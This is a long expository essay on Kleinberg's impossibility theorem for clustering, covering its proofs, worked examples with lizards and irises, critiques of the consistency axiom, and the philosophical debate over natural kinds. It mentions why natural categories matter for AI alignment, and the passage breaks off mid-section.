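# Impossibility results for clustering and the idea of objectively natural categories

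## What does a clustering method do, and what would make a category natural?

Cluster analysis, or clustering, aims to sort objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Biologists use it to distinguish species, doctors to classify diseases, archaeologists to sort settlements into periods, and companies to divide up their customers. As a computational tool, it dates to the 1960s and began in biological taxonomy, according to Kapp-Joswig and Keller's survey *Clustering* (2022). A clustering program takes the objects and some measure of how alike they are and returns groups, without any correct answers to learn from.

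Philosophers have long asked a related question about categories in general. Gold seems to be a category that chemists found, while "songs for a long drive" seems to be one that somebody made up. Is this a real difference, or do the two categories differ only in how useful and familiar they are? Clustering bears on this question because it requires an explicit rule for sorting things, and mathematicians can prove what such rules can and cannot do. The best-known result of this kind is in computer scientist Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), which showed that no rule returning a single grouping can have three simple properties at once.

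### From animals to distances

Suppose a zoologist catches six lizards, A to F, with lengths of 10, 11, 15, 18, 20 and 25 centimetres. We can treat each lizard as a point on a line and use the difference in length between two lizards to measure how unlike they are.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| **C** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
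| **D** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| **E** | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **F** | 15 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A table like this is a *distance function*, a rule that gives each pair of distinct points a positive number, the same in both directions. The distance from a point to itself is zero. Distances on a map also obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going straight. The lizards' distances obey it too, but a distance function doesn't have to. If a wine taster scores how different each pair of wines is, the scores may well violate the triangle inequality, but one can still cluster the wines.

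When each object has more than one measurement, somebody has to combine them into a single distance. The classic practice data set, which the statistician Ronald Fisher made famous, holds 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, the length and width of the sepals and petals. The first flower has the values 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, and the second has 4.9, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.2. Squaring the four differences, adding them up and taking the square root gives a distance of 0.54. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to four dimensions.

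A *partition* divides a set into non-overlapping groups that together cover it. Two partitions of the lizards are {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F} and {A, B, C, D, E}, {F}. The first is a *refinement* of the second because each of its groups lies inside a group of the second. In many pairs, neither partition refines the other, as with {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} and {A, B, C, D, E}, {F}. Six lizards have 203 possible partitions. A *clustering function* is a rule that takes a distance function on a set of points and returns exactly one partition of that set.

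A clustering can also include several levels of detail at once. A *hierarchy* is a family of nested clusters, running from the single points up to the whole set. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) requires that the family contain the whole set and every single point, and that any two of its clusters either share no members or lie one inside the other. The paper's smallest example has four points, with {1, 2} and {3, 4} between the single points and the full set. For the lizards, one hierarchy consists of the six single animals, then {A, B}, {D, E}, {C, D, E} and {A, B, C, D, E}, and finally all six together. Biological classification is also a hierarchy, with species inside genera and genera inside families.

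### Two methods and six lizards

The hierarchy just given comes from *single linkage*, one of the oldest clustering methods. It starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other.

| Distance of the merge | Groups after it |
|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E}, {F} |
| 2 | {A, B}, {C}, {D, E}, {F} |
| 3 | {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F} |
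| 4 | {A, B, C, D, E}, {F} |
| 5 | {A, B, C, D, E, F} |

At the third step, C joins D and E because C is 3 away from D. C is 5 away from E, but only the distance between the closest pair matters. Without a stopping rule, single linkage produces the whole hierarchy. Adding a rule such as "stop when two groups remain" makes it a clustering function, which here gives {A, B, C, D, E} and {F}.

The other method, *k-means*, is probably the most popular clustering method. The user fixes a number k, and the method chooses k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centre. The best centre for any group is its mean. Because every point goes to its nearest centre, each group on a line must be an unbroken stretch. With k = 2, there are therefore only five ways to divide the row of lizards.

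| Partition | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| {A}, {B, C, D, E, F} | 110.8 |
| {A, B}, {C, D, E, F} | 53.5 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} | 40 |
| {A, B, C, D}, {E, F} | 53.5 |
| {A, B, C, D, E}, {F} | 74.8 |

The partition with the smallest sum is {A, B, C}, {D, E, F}. Its centres are 12 and 21, and its sum is (4 + 1 + 9) + (9 + 1 + 16) = 40. The partition that single linkage returns has a sum of 74.8.

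Nobody can check every partition of a large data set, so programs usually use a short cut called Lloyd's algorithm. It chooses k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Starting from 10 and 25, it finds the best partition of the lizards in a single round. Starting from 10 and 11, it arrives at {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, with centres at 10.5 and 19.5. Lizard C, at 15, is then equally far from both centres, so a program that leaves tied points where they are will stop there, with a sum of 53.5. To deal with this, people usually run the algorithm from several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the lowest sum.

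Although k-means computes means, it needs only the distances between points, not their positions. This is because the sum of squares within a group equals the sum of the squared distances between all its pairs, divided by the number of points in the group. For A, B and C that is (1 + 16 + 25) / 3 = 14, as before. So k-means with a fixed k can count as a clustering function too.

Both methods were given the same six animals and distances and told to make two groups, but they place D and E differently. Both answers are arithmetically correct. Single linkage considers only separation, so it cuts the row at its widest gap, the 5 centimetres between E and F. This puts A and E in the same group although they are 10 centimetres apart, because a chain of intermediate lizards links them. K-means aims for homogeneity. It heavily penalizes large distances inside a group and takes little account of gaps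 between groups, so it cuts between C and D, which are only 3 centimetres apart. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, draws this contrast and concludes that no method is universally best, because what counts as a good cluster depends on what the clusters are for.

The same thing happens with real data. Kapp-Joswig and Keller ran both methods on the irises, which botanists assign to three species. With three groups requested, k-means reproduced 89% of the botanists' labels and single linkage reproduced 68%. But when they cut the single-linkage hierarchy at a chosen distance instead, they got seven clusters, and after they set aside the small ones as noise, the match rose to 98%. Scoring the methods this way also assumes that the botanists' species are the right answer, and there is no such answer to check against when somebody clusters things that nobody has classified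 before.

### Found categories and made ones

Philosophers use the term *natural kinds* when they discuss what would make one of these groupings right, and not just right for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a kind as natural if it reflects the structure of the natural world and not the interests and actions of human beings. *Realists* hold that at least some of our groupings do this. *Conventionalists* hold that none do, and that sorting things for a chemist's purposes reflects the structure of nature no better than sorting them for a cook's.

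Li's (2022) thesis *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, which connects this debate to clustering, compares two examples. The realist's favourite is the chemical elements. Chemists sort atoms by the number of protons in the nucleus, and the resulting groups have sharp boundaries. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon 18, and no atom falls in between. The classification also had successes that its inventor could not have arranged. Dmitri Mendeleev's first periodic table had gaps, and he correctly predicted properties of elements that nobody had yet discovered. One could instead sort the elements by the number of letters in their names, or by whether they occur in doorknobs, which a doorknob manufacturer might find useful. But sorting them in these ways probably would not have helped anyone learn about undiscovered elements.

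Conventionalists use music as an example. Listeners sort songs into jazz, hip hop and country, but streaming services also sort them into playlists like "Songs to Sing in the Car", which puts a folk rock hit from 1971 next to a recent pop song. Millions of people listen to such playlists. Runners have reason to sort songs by tempo, and young pianists by key. Each of these groupings is useful. It seems odd to call one of them the true division of music, and it is not clear what could show that it was.

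Chlorine matters more to the argument than music genres do, because realism only requires some categories to be natural. A realist can concede that music genres aren't, but a conventionalist has to account for chlorine. Conventionalists usually reply that the periodic table predicts what chemists chose to predict, so its success still reflects an interest. *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* (Chakravartty, 2022) reports a significant shift towards "more conventionalist-sounding positions", even among philosophers who study scientific classification.

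People who cluster data have their own version of the split. A market researcher may want to divide customers into manageable segments whether or not any real boundary runs between them, while a biologist looking for species wants the boundaries to be real. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, calls these constructive and realist aims, and warns those with realist aims that the data alone will not reveal real structure. A category can be real and still leave no trace in a particular data set. In his example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way, and then no clustering of the answers will recover the two sexes. Somebody has to decide what kind of real difference is of interest and how it would show up in the measurements.

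### Three separate questions

The claim that some categories are natural, or that none are, runs together several questions which have different answers and call for different evidence.

1. Given a distance function, is there a best way to cluster the points?
2. Can anyone justify one distance function over another?
3. Can one define categories without using distances at all?

Choosing a clustering rule is a separate problem from choosing the distances. In the lizard example, the distances were fixed, but two sensible rules produced different partitions. Kleinberg's theorem concerns the choice of rule and takes the distances as given.

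But somebody chose those distances. The zoologist measured length and not weight, colour or venom. In Li's example, a credit card company clusters its customers using a distance that multiplies the difference in gender (coded 0, 1 or 2) by 5, multiplies the difference in age by 0.5, and adds the differences in number of children, tax bracket and miles to the nearest city. Under this formula, a man and a woman are as far apart as two men ten years apart in age, if each pair is otherwise alike. Nothing in the customer records shows that the figure should be ten years rather than two or forty, so even a perfect clustering rule would produce groups that depend on an arbitrary formula. Li argues that basing the distances on how similar things really are would be circular, because we call humans more similar to gorillas than to elephants partly because humans and gorillas are both apes, and we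 defend the category of apes by saying that its members are similar.

Natural categories might also be defined without distances. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look at information that different parts of the world share. One of their examples is temperature, which is the same in every large chunk of a gas at equilibrium and so can be measured from any of them. Kleinberg's theorem would not apply to a definition like this, because the definition has no distance function, though it might depend on other kinds of choices.

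Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care whether categories are natural because people state their intentions in human categories, such as harm or honesty. Wentworth and Lorell open their paper by asking when robust translation between human and AI concepts is possible. If the world determines the important categories, an AI that learns about the world should end up with categories close to ours. But if our interests determine them, the AI could predict everything we can observe and still have no concept that matches what we mean by "harm".

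## Why can no clustering function satisfy Kleinberg's three axioms?

Single linkage and k-means grouped the lizards differently, and both groupings were defensible. Kleinberg listed properties that any reasonable clustering function ought to have and asked which functions have all of them, rather than trying to choose between the two methods. He took this approach from economics, where its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

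Arrow studied procedures that turn many people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his four conditions. The procedure must handle any rankings people might have, respect unanimous preferences, avoid always following one particular person, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four. In Kleinberg's version, a table of distances replaces people's rankings, and a partition replaces the collective ranking.

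### The axioms

Write d for a distance function, f for a clustering function, and f(d) for the partition that f returns when given d.

*Scale-invariance* means that f(αd) = f(d) for every distance function d and every positive number α. If the zoologist switches from centimetres to inches, every distance shrinks by the same factor, and the groups should stay the same.

*Richness* means that for every partition of the points, there is some distance function d for which f returns that partition. The user doesn't rule out any partition before seeing the distances. K-means with k = 2 violates richness because it can return only partitions with exactly two groups, which make up 31 of the 203 partitions of the six lizards.

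*Consistency* concerns what happens when the distances change in a way that favours the existing answer. Suppose f(d) is the partition Γ. A second distance function d′ is a *strengthening* of d for Γ if

- d′(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) whenever i and j are in the same group of Γ, and
- d′(i, j) ≥ d(i, j) whenever i and j are in different groups of Γ.

Consistency requires that f(d′) = Γ for every such d′. Suppose a program has put A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in another. If D, E and F then turn out to be ten centimetres longer than the zoologist thought, the program should have even more reason to separate the two groups.

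A strengthening can shorten one distance inside a group drastically and leave all the others unchanged. The proofs below depend on this freedom. It also makes consistency the most contentious of the axioms, as Kuroda and colleagues note, because it lets new clusters form inside an old one.

### A contradiction with three points

Take three points, and list their distances in the order d(1, 2), d(1, 3), d(2, 3). Suppose that f gives these two answers:

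- for the distances (1, 2, 2), the partition {1, 2}, {3};
- for the distances (1, 1, 1), a single group {1, 2, 3}.

Both seem sensible. In the first case, point 3 is twice as far from the others as they are from each other. In the second, all the points are equally far apart, so there is no reason to single one out.

Halving the distances in the first case gives (0.5, 1, 1), and by scale-invariance f must still return {1, 2}, {3}. But moving points 1 and 2 closer together also turns (1, 1, 1) into (0.5, 1, 1). Since f had put all three points in one group, this only shortens a distance within a group, so it is a strengthening. By consistency, f must still return {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result.

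So a scale-invariant and consistent function cannot give both answers we started with. It could avoid the problem by never putting all three points in one cluster, but then it would not be rich.

### Any number of points

The same idea gives a short proof for larger sets. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) starts with the partition in which every point is alone. If f is rich, some distance function d₁ produces that partition, and another distance function d₂ produces a different one. Multiplying d₂ by a large enough number makes every distance at least as long as the corresponding distance in d₁, and by scale-invariance the output stays the same. But under d₁ every pair of points is in different groups, so lengthening any of the distances counts as a strengthening, and by consistency the scaled d₂ must also leave every point alone. This contradicts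 the choice of d₂, so no clustering function has all three properties.

In *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*, Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2018) start from the opposite case, with all the points in one group. If f ever returns this grouping, shrinking any of the distances is a strengthening, so f can never return any other.

These proofs use the two most extreme partitions, neither of which is much use for sorting things. Kleinberg also proved a stronger theorem: *if a clustering function is scale-invariant and consistent, then none of its outputs is a refinement of another.* Mathematicians call a collection of partitions with this property an *antichain*. Such a function therefore cannot return all the other partitions, even if it never returns the two extremes.

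The lizards from the previous section illustrate the proof. Suppose that f is scale-invariant and consistent, and that for the original lengths (10, 11, 15, 18, 20 and 25 centimetres) it returns {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F}. The shortest distance within a group is 1, between A and B, and the longest distance between groups is 15, between A and F. If every distance in another table is at most 1 within these groups and at least 15 between them, that table is a strengthening of the original, so f must return the same partition for it. Kleinberg calls (1, 15) a *forcing pair* for the partition. Because f is consistent, each of its outputs has a forcing pair (a, b), with a smaller than b.

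Suppose next that the zoologist catches six more lizards and also labels them A to F. Their lengths are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 30 centimetres, and f returns {A, B, C, D, E}, {F}. This is reasonable, since the first five lengths are evenly spaced and F is much longer. The shortest distance within a group is now 2 and the longest between groups is 20, so (2, 20) is a forcing pair for this coarser partition.

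The first partition is a refinement of the second, which makes it possible to construct a table of distances with three levels:

| Pair of lizards | Constructed distance | The same, times 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both in {A, B}, or both in {C, D, E} | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| One in {A, B}, the other in {C, D, E} | 2 | 15 |
| F and any other lizard | 20 | 150 |

In the middle column, every distance within {A, B, C, D, E} is at most 2, and F is 20 away from everything else. The pair (2, 20) therefore forces f to return {A, B, C, D, E}, {F}. In the right-hand column, the distances within {A, B} and {C, D, E} are below 1, and all the others are at least 15. The pair (1, 15) therefore forces f to return {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F}. But the two columns differ only in scale, so f must return the same partition for both. So f cannot give both of the answers we supposed.

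The general proof replaces these numbers with letters. Let (a₀, b₀) be a forcing pair for the finer partition and (a₁, b₁) one for the coarser. Let a₂ be a middle distance no greater than a₁, and let ε be a distance smaller than a₀a₂/b₀. Points in the same fine group get distances of at most ε, points that share only a coarse group get distances between a₂ and a₁, and all other pairs get at least b₁. This table forces the coarse partition. Multiplying it by b₀/a₂ brings the smallest distances below a₀, since εb₀/a₂ < a₀, and makes all the others at least b₀, since they were at least a₂. The rescaled table therefore forces the fine partition.

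The contradiction comes from the middle row of the table. A distance between {A, B} and {C, D, E} has to count as short for the coarse partition and long for the fine one, and changing the scale is enough to turn one into the other. Rescaling doesn't work if neither partition refines the other. In that case, only the first partition puts some pair of points together, and only the second puts some other pair together. The first partition requires the first pair to be closer than the second pair, while the second partition requires the reverse, and rescaling can't change which of two distances is longer.

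The impossibility doesn't depend on unusual distances either. The table constructed above obeys the triangle inequality, and Kleinberg notes that essentially the same proof works for functions that accept only distances between points in ordinary space. That version requires choosing the middle distances more carefully. For example, ten small groups along a line can't all be equally far from one another, but the distances between them can all lie between a₂ and a₁ if a₂ is small enough.

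### What a scale-invariant and consistent function can return

Three points have five partitions. By the theorem, a scale-invariant and consistent function can only return one group every time, return three single points every time, or choose among the three partitions that separate one point from the other two. With more points, the function can have more partitions to choose from. Partitions with the same number of groups never refine one another, so a function that always makes three groups can return any of 90 partitions of six lizards, but it has to make three groups however the lizards are spread out.

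Kleinberg also proved the converse: for every antichain of partitions, some scale-invariant and consistent function returns exactly the partitions in it. If the antichain has only one member, the function can simply ignore the distances and always return that. Otherwise, his construction adds up the distances between all pairs of points that share a group, and chooses the partition in the antichain with the lowest total. This method is called *sum-of-pairs*. (A fixed order settles ties.)

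Scale-invariance is easy to check, because multiplying the distances by α multiplies every total by α and leaves the ranking alone.

For consistency, suppose that Γ has the lowest total, and that we shorten distances within its clusters and lengthen distances between them. Γ's total falls by the full amount of the shortening. Another partition's total falls only because of the shortened distances it also counts, and the other distances it counts have stayed the same or grown. So its total can't fall by more than Γ's does, and Γ still has the lowest total.

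The function can also return every partition in the antichain. For any such partition Γ of n points, we can make each distance within a group smaller than 1/n³ and each distance between groups at least 1. There are fewer than n² pairs, so Γ's total within-group distance is below 1. Any partition that puts together two points which Γ separates has a total of at least 1. The only other partitions are refinements of Γ, and an antichain that contains Γ contains none of them, so the function returns Γ. Without the restriction to an antichain, the function would always put every point on its own, for a total of zero.

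The converse shows that scale-invariance and consistency allow clustering functions that nobody would want to use. For example, the partitions {{1, 2}, {3, 4}} and {{1, 3}, {2}, {4}} of four points form an antichain. Sum-of-pairs then returns the first partition if d(1, 2) + d(3, 4) is less than d(1, 3), and the second if it is greater. The other three distances have no effect, yet the function satisfies both axioms. The axioms permit any antichain, so the user has to choose a sensible one.

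### Giving up one axiom at a time

The contradiction arises only when all three axioms are required, since for each pair there are clustering functions that satisfy both. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, changing only the rule for when to stop merging clusters.

| Stop merging when | Scale-invariant | Rich | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| k groups remain | yes | no | yes |
| the next link would be longer than a fixed distance r | no | yes | yes |
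| the next link would be longer than a fraction α of the largest distance | yes | yes | no |

The k-groups rule is scale-invariant because single linkage uses only the order of the distances, which doesn't change with the units. It is consistent because the links that hold each group together are at most as long as any distance between groups. A strengthening can only shorten those links and lengthen the distances between groups, so the method still joins the points within each group first. With more than one point, however, the rule is not rich, because the user fixes the number of groups in advance.

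If the method links lizards that are less than a fixed distance r apart, the number of groups can vary, but the result depends on the unit of measurement. With r = 3, the original lizards form {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F} when the zoologist measures them in centimetres. If she enters the lengths in millimetres without changing r, she gets six single lizards, and if she enters them in inches, she gets one group of six. The rule therefore fails scale-invariance. It is still rich, since any partition will result if the distances inside its groups are below r and those between its groups are above r. It is also consistent, because if distances inside groups do not grow and distances between groups do not shrink, every existing link remains and no link forms between groups.

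The remaining rule avoids an arbitrary unit by allowing links only up to a fraction α of the largest distance in the data. The largest distance among the original lizards is 15, so if α is one fifth, the method makes links of up to 3 and again returns {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F}. Now suppose that lizard F grows to 40 centimetres. F was already in a group of its own, so moving it further from the others is a strengthening. But the largest distance is now 30, so the method makes links of up to 6 and merges the other five lizards into one group, even though none of them has grown.

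The online exposition *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives an even smaller example. If all distances equal 1, the rule puts every point in its own cluster, because 1 exceeds the limit for joining points, which is a fraction α of the largest distance. Stretching one distance to 1/α raises the limit to 1, so all the points join into one cluster.

This last rule needs at least three points to be rich. With two points there is only one distance, so any two distance functions are multiples of each other. A scale-invariant function must give the same partition for all of them, so it can't produce both possible partitions. Kłopotek and Kłopotek present this as a refutation of Kleinberg's claim that any two of the axioms can hold together. Their argument is correct for two points, but Kleinberg's result for scale-invariance and richness explicitly assumes three or more.

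They make a better point with a deliberately useless rule that numbers all the partitions and uses the ratio of the shortest distance to the longest to decide which one to return. In principle, this rule is scale-invariant and rich. So a rule can meet two of the axioms without being a good way to cluster, as was also the case with sum-of-pairs.

### K-means and k-median

K-means fails richness, because it always returns k groups, and it also fails consistency. Single linkage with the k-groups rule fails only richness and satisfies the other two axioms. Kleinberg proved that consistency fails for a family of methods that choose k centres and assign each point to the nearest one. The family includes *k-median*, which minimises the sum of the distances to the centres instead of the sum of their squares. In his version the centres must be points from the data set, because a table of distances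 has no information about other locations.

Kleinberg's counterexample has a large group X and a small group Y. For example, X could have 100 points, all 10 apart, and Y could have 10 points, all 1 apart, with every point in X 11 away from every point in Y. With two centres, the best choice is one in each group, so the method returns X and Y as the clusters.

Now we divide X into two halves of 50 and shorten the distances inside each half from 10 to 1, leaving all other distances unchanged. This is a strengthening because all the shortened distances are inside X. The costs change as follows.

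| Position of the two centres | k-median, before | k-median, after | k-means, before | k-means, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in X, one in Y | **999** | 558 | **9,909** | 5,058 |
| One in each half of X | 1,090 | **208** | 11,010 | **1,308** |
| Both in Y | 1,108 | 1,108 | 12,108 | 12,108 |

After the change, both methods put one centre in each half of X, splitting it and attaching the ten points of Y to one of the halves, even though Y is as compact and as far from X as before. This happens because both methods minimise a sum over points, so larger groups affect the result more. Leaving Y without a centre puts ten points at a distance of 11 from the nearest centre, whereas leaving half of X without one now puts fifty points at a distance of 10. Ordinary k-means, whose centres are means, also changes its answer on these numbers.

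Kłopotek and Kłopotek consider Kleinberg's example eccentric, since the groups have very different sizes and the points would need a space with a great many dimensions. They give another in three dimensions with groups of equal size. The data form two V shapes, point to point, one opening to the left and the other to the right, with 1,000 points scattered along each of the four arms. K-means with k = 2 returns the two Vs. The right-hand V is then closed until its arms are nearly parallel. Its points get closer to one another and further from the left-hand V, so this is a strengthening. But closing the V also moves its centre to the right. The boundary halfway between the two centres moves with it, and about 200 points near where the right-hand V's arms meet end up in the left-hand group. So k-means can violate consistency on the sort of data that people use it for.

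Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David correctly report Kleinberg's result that centre-based methods violate consistency, but in the next paragraph they mistakenly list k-means, a centre-based method, among those that satisfy it.

### What the theorem covers

Kleinberg's theorem is about functions that take any distance function and return exactly one partition. Such a function must return a partition even when the data contain no clear groups, and it can't return groups at several levels of detail, as a hierarchy does. The theorem also concerns how a function's answers on different data sets relate, so it does not show that any particular data set lacks a best partition. Both answers for the two batches of lizards were acceptable, but no scale-invariant and consistent function could give both.

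Kleinberg thought the theorem helped explain why nobody had unified the many approaches to clustering, and that one could classify methods by which property they give up. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David go further and take it to indicate that there is no "ideal" clustering function, so people must choose one using what they know about the task. This follows if an ideal function would have all three properties, but that is a judgement about the axioms which the proof doesn't establish.

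The theorem takes the distances as given, so it would hold even if every set of objects had a uniquely correct distance function. But a realist who believed in such distances might not want scale-invariance. That axiom is attractive because people choose their units, and centimetres are no more natural than inches. A count of protons has no units to change. Single linkage with a fixed r is rich and consistent, and if the correct distances came with a natural unit like that, its dependence on scale would no longer be a defect.

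## Is the consistency axiom too strong?

Most critics of Kleinberg's theorem blame the consistency axiom. Suppose six pairs of points lie on a line, with the points in each pair 1 apart and the pairs starting at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The obvious clustering is six groups, one for each pair. If two of the gaps are widened so that the pairs start at 0, 10, 110, 120, 220 and 230, no distance within a pair changes and no distance between pairs shrinks. This is therefore a strengthening, and consistency requires the same six groups, but most people would now see three groups of four.

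This simplifies a picture in Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), where strengthening six good clusters produces data that divide better into three. They accept that the six clusters are no worse than before, but object that the grouping into three has improved even more, and consistency still requires the six clusters as the output.

New structure can also appear inside a group, as in Kleinberg's k-means example, where the large group split into two halves. In *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018) object that consistency requires such a group to stay whole, however distinct the halves are.

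In *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022) simulated points from eight bell-shaped clusters, ran k-means with different numbers of groups, and looked for the number after which an extra group explained little more of the variance. The result was clearly eight. After they moved the clusters apart in a way that consistency permits, the result was two, with a weaker case for four. Two groups now explained 78% of the variance, up from 50%.

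A clustering function receives one table of distances and keeps no record of earlier answers. This undermines a possible defence of consistency, that it has nothing to do with what looks natural and only requires a method that has found six groups to keep them when the evidence for them gets stronger. The table for the widened gaps also strengthens the evidence for three groups of four if, for example, the pairs started at 0, 10, 100, 110, 200 and 210. Someone who thinks three was the right answer for those positions has just as good a reason to keep three.

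### Weaker versions of the axiom

Kleinberg also considered a weaker axiom, *refinement-consistency*, which lets a strengthening split the groups that the function returned but not change them in any other way. This axiom is still incompatible with scale-invariance and richness together, but only because richness includes the partition in which every point is alone. Nothing in that partition can be split, so the short proof that starts from it still works. Kleinberg dropped this one partition from the richness requirement, called the result *near-richness*, and showed that it is compatible with scale-invariance and refinement-consistency.

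Single linkage satisfies them if it links any two points whose distance is at most α times the shortest distance in the data, where α is at least 1. The two closest points are then always in the same group, so a strengthening can't increase the shortest distance or the limit on links. It can't reduce distances between groups either, so no new link can form between them. Existing groups may still break up, sometimes for odd reasons. With α = 3, the six lizards from the earlier sections form {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F}. If B turns out to be 10.5 centimetres long instead of 11, the shortest distance halves, the limit drops from 3 to 1.5, and C, D and E separate although nothing about them has changed.

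Giving up the all-singletons partition is a small concession, but refinement-consistency doesn't answer the main objection. In the twelve-point example, the six groups should merge into three, and the axiom only permits splits.

A still weaker version of consistency is compatible with both scale-invariance and full richness for three or more points. It requires only that one of the two partitions, before or after the strengthening, be a refinement of the other. Single linkage satisfies all three conditions when its distance limit is a fixed fraction of the largest distance. If the largest distance grows or stays the same, every old link survives, so groups can only merge. If it shrinks, no new link can form between groups, so they can only split.

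Kłopotek and Kłopotek object that such an axiom hardly constrains anything, because strengthening and rescaling can then turn any clustering into any other. With the rule just described, stretching one distance can join all the points, as the previous section showed. Shortening distances is then enough to reach any other table of distances, up to scale.

Strazzeri and Sánchez-García still require the clustering to stay the same, but they restrict how the distances may change. Under their *monotonic consistency*, a single increasing function stretches the distances between groups, and its inverse shrinks those within them. For example, one could double every distance between groups and halve every distance within them. Equal distances must therefore change by the same amount if they are both between groups or both within groups. In the twelve-point example, all the neighbouring pairs were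 equally far apart, so one could no longer widen just two of the gaps.

They also say that this stops the halves of a group from separating, because longer distances within a group must shrink by at least as much as shorter ones. But this requirement applies to the absolute amount of shrinkage, not the proportion. Distances of 2 within each half and 10 between the halves may both shrink by 1.9, to 0.1 and 8.1, which makes the halves far more distinct for any scale-invariant method.

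Strazzeri and Sánchez-García prove that monotonic consistency is compatible with scale-invariance and richness by constructing a method that has all three. The method numbers the points in advance and links each point to its nearest neighbour if that neighbour is unique and has a higher number. Numbering the lizards from A to F produces {A, B}, {C, D, E}, {F}, while numbering them from F to A produces {A, B}, {C}, {D, E, F}. The distances are the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the arbitrary order. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García use this version only for the proof, and in applications they take the order from other information about the points.

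Another way to weaken the consistency axiom is to keep only half of it. *Inner consistency* covers changes that only shorten distances within groups, and *outer consistency* covers changes that only lengthen distances between them. Ackerman and colleagues showed in 2010 that each half alone still contradicts scale-invariance and richness. The two short proofs in the previous section also show this, because the proof that starts from single points only lengthens distances between groups, and the proof that starts from a single group only shortens distances within it.

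For points in ordinary space, there may be no actual change to which inner consistency applies. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom*, consider four or more groups of points in a plane, with no three points on a line. The distances between groups then fix the position of every point, so shortening any distance within a group changes at least one distance between groups.

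### Scoring partitions

Ackerman and Ben-David apply the axioms to something other than a clustering function. Their *clustering-quality measure* takes a distance function and a partition and returns a number for how good that partition is. The axioms become:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves every score unchanged.
- *Consistency*: strengthening a partition never makes its own score worse.
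- *Richness*: every partition, apart from the single group and the all-singletons partition, scores best for some distance function.

These requirements don't conflict. When the gaps between the twelve points widen, the score of the six pairs must not get worse, but the score of the three larger groups can improve more and overtake it.

To prove that the axioms are compatible, they construct a score called *Relative Margin*. Given one representative from each group, the ratio for every other point is its distance to its own group's representative divided by its distance to the nearest other representative. The score is the lowest average ratio over all choices of representatives, and lower is better.

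The lizards can be divided into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, with A and D as representatives. B is 1 from A and 7 from D, so its ratio is 1/7. The ratios for C, E and F are 3/5, 2/10 and 7/15. The average is 0.35, and no other choice of representatives gives a lower average for this partition.

Rescaling cancels out of every ratio. A strengthening never increases a ratio's numerator or decreases its denominator, so the average can't rise for any choice of representatives. To show richness, one can set all distances within the desired groups to 1 and all others to 10. The desired partition then scores 1/10, and no other partition scores lower. Some can tie with it, but less regular distances remove the ties.

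The formula printed in the paper instead divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, whichever groups they belong to. This version violates consistency. Suppose points at 0, 1 and 2 form the groups {0, 2} and {1}. The printed formula gives a score of 1/2. Shortening the distance between 0 and 2 from 2 to 1.5 is a strengthening, but the score worsens to 2/3. The proof works only if the numerator is the distance to the point's own representative.

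The three axioms also admit some absurd scores, such as one that equals Relative Margin when two particular points share a group and twice Relative Margin when they don't. Ackerman and Ben-David exclude such scores with a fourth axiom, *isomorphism invariance*. If swapping points around turns one partition into another without changing any distances, both partitions must get the same score. Relative Margin also satisfies this axiom, because it uses only distances.

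The objective that k-means minimises does not qualify as a score. It changes with the units, and adding a group almost always lowers it, so finer partitions almost always look better. Dividing by its value for a single group removes the dependence on units but not the bias towards more groups.

Choosing the partition with the best score must violate Kleinberg's original consistency when there are four or more points, because this procedure is scale-invariant and can return a partition for some distances and a refinement of it for others. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn make this their main complaint in *Clustering Redemption* (2018), because people use a score to find the best partition, and Ackerman and Ben-David's axiom does not guarantee that this partition remains the best.

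### Letting the number of groups change

Cohen-Addad and colleagues propose *refined consistency*, which requires a strengthening to leave the partition unchanged only when the "right" number of groups also stays the same. They determine that number from a cost function. For each number k, they divide the lowest possible cost with k − 1 groups by the lowest possible cost with k groups, and they choose the k with the largest ratio. This is a form of the "elbow method", which many people use, and it excludes the single group and the all-singletons partition.

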